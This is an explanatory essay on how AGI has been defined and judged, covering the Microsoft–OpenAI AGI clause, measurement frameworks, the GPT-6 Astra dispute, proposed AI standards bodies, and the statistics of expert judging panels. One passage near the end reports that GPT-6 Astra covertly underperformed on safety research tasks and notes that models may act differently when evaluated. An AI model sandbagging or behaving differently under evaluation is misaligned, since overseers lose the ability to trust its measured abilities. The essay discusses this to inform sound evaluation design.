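In February 2026, when OpenAI announced new investors, the two companies said in a joint statement that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for deciding whether AGI had been achieved were unchanged (OpenAI (2026)). They did not quote the definition, and they do not appear to have publicly named a panel member or published any criteria before the clause ended two months later.

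### Dates in place of a verdict

On April 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the clause with fixed dates and a cap on total payments. OpenAI would share the same percentage of its revenue with Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to the cap (OpenAI, 2026). GeekWire, citing The Information, gave the cap as $38 billion. Microsoft kept its licence through 2032, but it was no longer exclusive.

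| Period | Who could decide that AGI had arrived | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to October 2025 | OpenAI | Microsoft would lose rights to OpenAI's technology |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI, with a panel's agreement | The revenue share and Microsoft's exclusive rights would end, and its research rights might end early |
| Since April 2026 | Nobody, for this purpose | Nothing |

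The announcement did not mention AGI, so Willison inferred from its phrase about technology progress that the clause had ended. Directions on Microsoft (2026) read the phrase the same way. Field (2026) noted in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead* that OpenAI might now never have to announce that it had reached AGI.

The companies had replaced an open-ended standard with a rule. Both can check a date and add up payments, so they have much less to argue about. But the date is unrelated to the clause's original purpose. If OpenAI builds a system in 2028 that outperforms people at most work, Microsoft can use it on the same terms as a chatbot.

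The change does not prove that the panel would have failed, because the companies had other reasons to renegotiate. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon and other cloud providers, which the old terms restricted. In *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning*, published in Sources, the journalist Alex Heath concluded that this access was worth more to OpenAI than "whatever AGI meant". He also thought the panel had looked like "a recipe for a nasty lawsuit".

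### Turning the concept into a measurement

Researchers had meanwhile tried to define AGI more carefully than the contract did. In 2023 a Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris published *Levels of AGI*, which graded systems by how well they performed and the range of tasks they covered. An "emerging" AGI is at least equal to an unskilled person. A "competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks, and the next two levels require the 90th and 99th percentiles. A "superhuman" system, the top level, outperforms everyone. The team rated ChatGPT and its rivals as "emerging".

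The levels replace a yes-or-no question with a scale, but Morris and colleagues did not supply the tests. Someone still has to list the tasks and decide whether "most" means 51% of them or 90%. OpenAI's five-level scale of 2024 was vaguer. Its top level was AI that could do the work of an organisation, and Fortune (2024) complained that the scale did not specify which level was AGI.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues went further in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) by giving AI models a percentage score. They defined AGI as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. The score covers ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from decades of human test results. Each ability, such as knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, vision or memory, contributes up to ten points. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got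 full marks for mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories.

Equal weights are a choice that makes the total easy to calculate. A model with full marks in nine abilities and nothing for memory would score 90%, even though an employee who forgot each day's work overnight would be of little use on a long project. Fares Fourati objected in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) that an average lets strengths make up for serious gaps. The simplest alternative is to multiply the ten scores together and take the tenth root. The same model would then score zero, which seems too harsh for something so capable. No test result can show which calculation is right, because they depend on different ideas of what "general" requires.

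The psychological theory also describes people, and people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. Someone who reads well, for example, can usually remember yesterday's conversation. A model may not follow this pattern, so a test that predicts a person's wider abilities well may not predict a model's.

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also divides cognition into ten abilities, but it includes some that Hendrycks and colleagues did not score separately, such as social cognition and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). Researchers would test a model on each ability and compare its results with the spread of results from a broad sample of adults. This gives a profile instead of a total, so a strength in one ability cannot hide a weakness in another.

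A profile still depends on which people the model is compared with. A model that beats 60% of all adults at bookkeeping may be worse than any professional bookkeeper. The 2023 levels compared models with skilled adults instead. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, responded to the phrase "smarter than humans" by asking, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" She also asked which tools and memory a model should have during the test. That choice can greatly affect a model's score, as Astra's two very different results on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

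### The dispute over Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, said at the briefing that people might look back and say AGI arrived at about this time, and that "it might be about this model". He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. The following Monday, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

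Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, asked Johnson and Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, about these claims. Walsh doubted that Astra had "matched all human cognitive capabilities" and was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. Johnson did not think Astra had achieved AGI either, because no definition of AGI was stable enough to judge it against.

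Brockman and Walsh could both be right about what Astra can do. Brockman stressed that it could use a computer to work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages, often faster than a person, which Walsh did not deny. Brockman did not claim that Astra could do everything an eight-year-old can. Watching Astra finish a tax form and then fail a child's puzzle would therefore not show which of them was using "AGI" correctly.

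Whether a model counts as AGI can depend heavily on how the term is defined. Suppose a model outperforms the typical skilled worker at 70% of computer-based tasks. It has no body and cannot form lasting memories, but it gets full marks for Hendrycks's other nine abilities.

| Definition | Is the model AGI? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Perhaps, if only computer-based work counts |
| DeepMind's "competent" level (2023) | Yes, if 70% counts as "most" |
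| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | No, it scores 90% |
| DeepMind's taxonomy (2026) | No single answer, but the profile shows the missing memory |
| Matching all human cognitive capabilities | No |

All five rows describe the same model with the same abilities. People who argue over whether the second row or the last is right are arguing about what the word should mean, much like the people in Gallie's example who argue over whether a picture is a work of art.

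Part of the dispute over Astra was factual, though. People who accept the definition in OpenAI's charter, which refers to most economically valuable work, can ask how much of that work Astra does better than the people now paid for it. Epoch AI's trial on its own work is some evidence against Brockman, since even GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, fell short of what Epoch expects of an employee. One organisation's tasks cannot represent a whole economy, but they are closer than games to the work the charter describes.

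Johnson thought the charter's definition was flawed because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and because the definition leaves out qualities such as care and ethical judgement. Her objection matters most to someone who wants AGI to mean general intelligence, and less to an investor or a government worried about jobs, for whom economic value may be the right thing to measure.

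Even the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3 did not claim that Astra was AGI. Walsh thought the ARC-AGI-3 games tested only part of intelligence, mainly the ability to adapt to something new, and doubted that there would ever be a single test for AGI.

### Experts and interested parties

Brockman and Huang both had money at stake. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nvidia sells the chips that companies need to build such models. Walsh suggested OpenAI needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds. But Altman had as much reason as Brockman to promote the company, and shortly before the release he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while also saying it was "sort of" here. A financial interest is a good reason to ask someone for evidence, but it does not reliably predict what they will say.

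Much less was at stake in Brockman's remark once the clause had ended. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have sent the question to the panel, and if the panel had agreed, OpenAI's obligation to share revenue would have ended. Microsoft's lawyers would presumably have examined the briefing closely. By September nothing in the contract depended on such a declaration, so Brockman could welcome reporters to the AGI era without having to prove it had begun.

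Expert judgement can work even when the parties have opposed interests. Companies often let an independent accountant settle the final price after a merger, although every dollar the buyer saves comes from the seller. The accountant can rely on agreed accounting standards and many similar cases, whereas the AGI panel would have had a definition full of disputed words and no earlier case to compare with Astra.

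It would also have had to give a single verdict that could shift billions of dollars. A film studio that loses a ratings appeal will submit other films later, and it benefits when parents trust the system. Microsoft and OpenAI would have faced the AGI question only once, so the losing side would have had little reason to accept a verdict it disliked for the sake of future ones.

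## What a judging panel for AI capabilities would need

A standing body that judged every important model would have one advantage over the AGI panel. Developers would return to it with each release, so a company that lost one decision would still want the body to be credible. Three recent proposals describe such bodies, with very different powers.

### Three proposals

The mildest proposal copies the film ratings. An article in ProMarket, published by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, suggests voluntary ratings for AI products. Developers could submit a product to an independent evaluator, which would test it against public criteria and award a label such as "child-safe" or "mental-health appropriate". The article presents this as an alternative to incompatible state laws. Illinois had banned some kinds of AI therapy, for example, and California's legislators had proposed detailed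 rules for companion chatbots used by minors. A small company might have to build a different version for each state, much as studios once cut the same film several ways to satisfy local censors.

ProMarket credits the film ratings' success to public accountability and the studios' concern for their reputations, but omits cinemas' reluctance to book unrated films. An AI company that skipped its rating could still sell directly to customers, so app stores, schools or insurers would probably have to discourage the use of unrated products. Film-style labels also describe what a product is suitable for, not how capable it is. A panel of parents might judge "child-safe" quite well, but a government could not learn from their verdict whether the same model could attack a power grid.

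In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body for that second kind of question in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The new body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". The model's developer would share it with the body for review up to 30 days before release. Sharing would be voluntary at first, but once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could release it in the United States.

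The body would replace outdated or saturated tests, perhaps every three months. That interval is sensible, given that the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in about half a year. The body would at first design the new tests with the developers' help, and later write its own and keep them private. But experts could still read the same scores differently, and Hassabis does not explain how the body would then reach a decision.

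Hassabis' proposal for an AI standards body was popular with the people it would regulate. Peers' *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* lists Sam Altman and Satya Nadella among those who praised it. Hassabis hoped the body would be running by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

Mark Thomas, a Harvard law student, argued in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026) that the rules should have legal force from the start. Thomas reasoned that a company that spends longer on safety tests than its competitors releases its models later and loses customers. Under the proposal, Congress would therefore require every large developer to take part. The Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group, would write the rules, and a new government agency would approve them.

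In his example, a developer whose model scores above a set level on a test of biological risk must run further tests and submit the results before release. If the developer releases the model anyway, the Forum can suspend the model and fine the company. If the Forum does nothing, the agency could sue. The agency's power to sue would correct a fault in the film system, where nobody can appeal against a lenient rating. Small changes, such as replacing a benchmark, would take effect immediately, and the agency could suspend them afterwards. Larger changes would need public comment and should take months.

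### Who pays and who controls

Hassabis and Thomas both want the industry to fund the body. Hassabis thinks it will need a lot of money for computing power and expert staff, and Thomas adds that government pay limits would make it hard to hire people who can interpret a developer's internal data. But the body may judge the companies that fund it too leniently.

This would probably be a bigger problem in AI than in finance, judging by FINRA's own figures. FINRA has a budget of $1.3 billion and more than 3,000 member firms, so the average firm contributes about 0.03% of FINRA's income. Thomas expects an AI body to have about a dozen members. If they paid equal shares, each would provide about 8%, and a company that left a voluntary body could force it to dismiss one employee in twelve. Thomas's law would remove that threat, because a company could not leave and keep operating. Hassabis's body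 would face the threat in its first, voluntary phase, when it would also have the least reputation to protect it.

Thomas also replies that companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying, so a formal process would at least let outsiders watch. That may make his proposed body better than the current arrangement, but it does not make it independent. The SEC currently requires most of FINRA's directors to come from outside the industry. Thomas would give every member company a seat and add independent directors, but he doesn't specify how many. If twelve companies had seats, the board would need at least thirteen independent directors to outvote them.

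The ProMarket article also warns of "certification theater" and of a few dominant firms imposing their own standards. It recommends that state attorneys general prosecute companies that lie about their ratings and monitor the rating body itself. It also recommends governing the body like the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and divides its votes equally among industrial, environmental and community members. A decision needs the support of all three groups. This rule would stop developers from pushing through a lenient criterion, but it would also let them block a strict one, which could be serious if the body had 30 days to decide about a dangerous model.

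Thomas admits that finance has had scandals under this system. In 1994 economists reported that dealers on the Nasdaq exchange avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the dealers' margins wide. The SEC later required seats for the public on the governing board. The dealers' practice was much like a professional norm, but it benefited them at their customers' expense. Experts who have all worked for AI companies might likewise agree that some risk is normal because they are used to it.

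Hollywood can avoid conflicts of interest among its raters because millions of parents have no connection to the film business. Far fewer people both have the skill to judge a research engineer's work and have never worked for an AI developer, invested in one or hoped for a job there.

### Where models differ from films

A panel judging an AI model can see only a sample of what it does, whereas nine parents rating a film can watch all of it in two hours, and later audiences will see the same scenes. If the panel examined 300 sessions, a model that did something dangerous in 1% of sessions would still have about a 5% chance of doing nothing dangerous in the sample and passing, since 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05. If customers then ran a million sessions a day, the model would do something dangerous in about 10,000 of them.

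A model's abilities also depend on the software around it, which is why Astra got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 (Buntz, 2026, Research & Development World). OpenAI also revised five of its published metrics after the launch, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. CARA can rate each edited version of a film separately because a producer makes only a few, but a model's customers connect it to new tools all the time. A panel would have to specify which tools its verdict covered and reopen the case when someone added an important one.

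Misjudging an AI model can also do more harm than misrating a film. A family that dislikes a PG-13 film can walk out of the cinema. Thomas argues that some harms from AI would be irreversible and too large for any court to compensate, so somebody has to examine the model before its release.

A less obvious difference is whose opinion the panel's judgments could be checked against. CARA's raters try to predict what most American parents think, and a good enough survey of parents would show whether they were right. AI evaluation is a young profession with no agreed membership, so it is unclear whom a panel would survey. Even a perfect survey of experts would not establish what a model can do, because their opinion is only evidence about the model, whereas parents' opinion is the standard that a film rating has to meet. Experts could all believe that a model cannot build a working cyberattack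 and be proved wrong when it builds one.

Finally, an AI model, unlike a film, may behave differently when it is being judged. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had covertly underperformed on some safety research tasks. A panel should therefore see records of a model's ordinary work as well as tests arranged for the judges.

### How often experts agree

The most useful evidence about such judges comes from AI safety research, where it is often impossible to check who is right. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examines whether AI models can tell which of two research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. This first required measuring how much the researchers agreed with one another.

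Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each set of three, first alone and then in two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores. The two pairs did not confer, so Baig and colleagues could compare one pair's opinions with the other's.

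| Judgements compared | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strongly confident, before discussion | 59% |
| Strongly confident, after discussion | 68% |

Overall agreement was close to the 50% expected by chance both before and after the discussions. Agreement rose only among judgements in which the researchers said they were strongly confident. Talking to a colleague may have helped them recognise which of their opinions deserved confidence, rather than bringing everyone's opinions closer together. But the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons, and one researcher supplied about half of the judgements behind it.

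For the benchmark, the team kept 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. Among researchers who had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%, but this covered only 50 of the pairs.

The 77% therefore applies to fairly clear cases. It also measures how often a researcher agreed with one colleague, not how often either was right. Two researchers who were each right 87% of the time and made independent mistakes would agree in 0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 77% of cases, but two researchers with the same wrong theory could agree just as often.

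An AI model sorted 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a colleague can quickly correct. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work on future models, which an experiment might settle. In another 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility, like the supporters in Gallie's championship who disagreed about what good play was. A panel could reduce this last kind by fixing the weights in advance, though somebody would still have to choose them.

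Low agreement can also make a panel's result meaningless. In a side experiment comparing proposals by people with proposals by AI, each kind won about half the time. The judges also agreed with one another only about half the time, so Baig and colleagues concluded that the apparent tie was mostly noise.

AI judges did worse on the 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the models tested in August, at 60%, and chance could explain the other models' scores. Some models changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the team swapped the order of the two proposals. Fable 5 improved with longer reasoning, from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort.

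### What nine judges can and cannot correct

A panel can be much more reliable than its members. Suppose nine judges vote on whether a model has crossed a threshold, each is right 77% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The 77% figure is not a measure of accuracy, but it gives a realistic starting point. The chance that exactly *k* judges are right is the number of ways to choose *k* judges from nine, multiplied by 0.77<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.23<sup>9−*k*</sup>.

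| Judges who are right | Probability |
|---|---|
| 9 | 9.5% |
| 8 | 25.6% |
| 7 | 30.6% |
| 6 | 21.3% |
| 5 | 9.5% |
| **Majority right** | **96.5%** |

Nine fairly good judges make an excellent panel, but if the judges were poor and each was right only 53% of the time, the majority would be right only 57% of the time.

Independence matters even more. Suppose that in 15% of cases something misleads all nine judges together, such as a polished demonstration that hides the model's weaknesses. In the other 85%, their mistakes are independent and each judge is right about 91% of the time, so each is still right in 77% of all cases. The majority is then almost always right except in the 15% of cases where every judge is misled. The panel's accuracy falls to about 85%, from the 96.5% it would reach if all mistakes were independent, and expanding the panel to ninety judges would not raise it.

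The same thing happens when judges give scores and the panel takes the average. Let each judge's error have variance σ², which is the average squared error if the judges are not biased in one direction. Let ρ be the correlation between any two judges' errors. The variance of the average adds up *n* individual variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², and divides the total by *n*²:

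Var(average) = [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] / *n*² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

As *n* grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, but the first does not change. Suppose judges estimate what percentage of an engineer's job a model can do, and each judge's typical error, σ, is 10 percentage points.

| Number of judges | Typical error of the average, ρ = 0 | Typical error of the average, ρ = 0.3 |
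|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 9 | 3.3 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| No limit | 0 | 5.5 |

If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.3, nine judges are less accurate together than three independent ones, and adding 91 more reduces the error by barely half a point. Finding judges who make different mistakes would help more. A panel could include people from several employers and fields, show some of them records of the model's work before its benchmark scores, and collect first votes before any discussion. Using nine copies of one AI model as judges would be close to the worst choice, since they would share nearly all their blind spots.

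In the TASTE data, Baig and colleagues averaged the early scores of confident researchers with those of their discussion partners. Agreement with the other pair was 57%, compared with 59% without averaging. Samples of 44 and 70 comparisons are too small to show that averaging never helps, but the result is a reason not to assume that sending nine experts a questionnaire and averaging their answers is enough.

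A stricter voting rule can make the more serious mistake less common, as CARA's two-thirds vote does. If a panel needed seven votes out of nine to declare a model below a threshold, independent judges who were right 77% of the time would wrongly clear a dangerous model in less than 0.1% of cases, compared with 3.5% under a simple majority. They would also fail to clear about a third of the safe models. The rule does not help when all nine judges have been misled together.

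### How fast mathematicians formed norms

Judges need shared norms about how to judge, and mathematicians have shown how quickly a profession can develop norms under pressure. About 60 mathematicians and other scholars met in Leiden in September 2025 to discuss the mechanisation of research, and a smaller group spent eight months drafting recommendations. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) asks researchers to disclose their use of AI, take full responsibility for their results, and give credit only to people. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and 4,445 people signed it.

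Abrishami reports in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In August, 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. These figures do not show how much of the rise was due to a disclosure norm. If authors used AI for 8% of preprints in April and 50% in August, and disclosed it in half of those preprints each time, the reported shares would still be 4% and 25%, even though authors were no more likely to disclose their use.

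There are other signs that people had begun to expect disclosure. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, describes opening every new paper in two fields during one week in September, noting any statement about AI, and writing politely to authors about their responsibility to report their methods. Such messages apply the kind of mild social pressure that sustains a norm. Maximilian Kaipel also made it easier to comply by releasing *mathAIdisclose*, an add-on for mathematicians' typesetting software that produces disclosures in a standard form.

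Authorship has been harder to settle. In May, OpenAI listed only itself as the author of a paper on a famous geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) notes that most publishers don't accept AI tools as authors, because a tool cannot take responsibility for a paper. But according to Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, several mathematicians declined to sign the Leiden Declaration because they thought an AI system that produced a valid proof could sometimes deserve authorship. Journals can enforce their rule only on the papers they publish, so a company can avoid it by posting a proof on its own website.

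The deepest disagreement is about the purpose of solving problems. In September, a week after AI solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics, 25 Fields medalists published a declaration (reproduced in Tao 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). They accepted that AI could solve major problems but called solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A famous problem used to be a good test because people could rarely solve one without finding new ideas that others could learn from. If AI can solve such a problem without that understanding, the test no longer measures what mathematicians valued in it.

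More than 7,000 people signed within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). In one of the responses, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agreed that understanding was the goal but argued that ideas of what counts as understanding, and even as a proof, had always changed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that others want mathematicians to avoid AI and AI companies altogether.

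The number of signatures is a poor measure of a norm because signing takes no effort. The medallists' declaration attracted more names than the Leiden one in far less time, but it contains nothing specific for mathematicians to do, so nobody can be caught breaking it. Breaches of the Leiden declaration can be identified, such as when an author leaves out a disclosure.

AI evaluators would probably find it harder to agree than mathematicians did. Mathematicians already had journals, an international union and a shared idea of proof, yet within a year they agreed only on a fairly easy and visible practice. Evaluators might agree as quickly to publish a test's settings or to vote before discussing a case, but they should not expect to agree within a year on what it means to replace a research engineer.

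### A division of labour

A body deciding whether a model could replace a research engineer should use its judges only for questions that tests cannot settle. It could start with rule-out evaluations. If a model cannot complete short, well-defined programming tasks under good conditions, it cannot do the job, and the body does not need to convene a panel.

If the model passes, the next step is to give it tests that it cannot have seen in training. Mathematicians have tried this in a project called First Proof. Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* described how they took small results from research, posted the problems, and encrypted their own proofs until a fixed date in February 2026. None of the organisers had ties to AI companies, according to The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026). One of them, Mohammed Abouzaid, had earlier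 turned down an invitation to write problems for a company's benchmark because he wanted a public, independent effort. The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) reported that a second round had ten problems and four AI teams.

The panel would judge the cases these tests left open. Its judges would read complete records of the model's work on real projects, including the failures, and compare them with published reference cases. A reference case might contain a week-long assignment, everything the model did, and the panel's verdict and reasons. New judges could train on these cases. The panel would also guard against an equivalent of ratings creep by comparing every new model with the original cases instead of the last model.

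The panel should publish its first votes and the minority's reasons. A five-to-four vote should worry a developer more than a unanimous one, and two years later anyone could check whether the dissenters were right. That would give judges some of the feedback that a company's staff lack when they judge their own model.

Once a year, the organisers could mix a few old case files in with the new ones without telling the judges which were which. An ability that alarmed the panel of 2026 might seem ordinary to later judges who work with better models every day. If the judges rated the old files lower than before, the organisers would know that the standard had moved and could ask whether there was a good reason.

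| Part | What it would do | Tried so far? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-out evaluations | Clear models that plainly lack the ability | Yes, by Anthropic, until its models passed most of them |
| Fresh tests | Measure ability on problems the model has not seen | Yes, in First Proof and in OpenAI's second version of ExploitBench; quarterly renewal by an outside body is a proposal |
| Panel | Judge work that tests cannot score | In part: Anthropic has surveyed its own staff, and TASTE tested experts on proposals rather than on models |
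| Published reference cases | Give judges fixed points for comparison | Yes, in British film classification; in AI, Anthropic has published examples of one model's mistakes |
| Recorded dissent | Show how close a decision was, and why | Yes, in courts; in AI, Anthropic has published survey counts |
| Scheduled re-rating | Detect drift in the judges | In part: the BBFC reviews its guidelines every four or five years, but no AI developer appears to have had judges rate old cases blind |

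Time would be the main practical difficulty. The TASTE researchers spent about half an hour on each set of three short proposals, including discussion. A record of a week's engineering might take a judge a full day to read properly, so twenty records would take four working weeks, almost all of Hassabis's 30 days. Developers would have to start handing over the records while their staff were still trying out the model.
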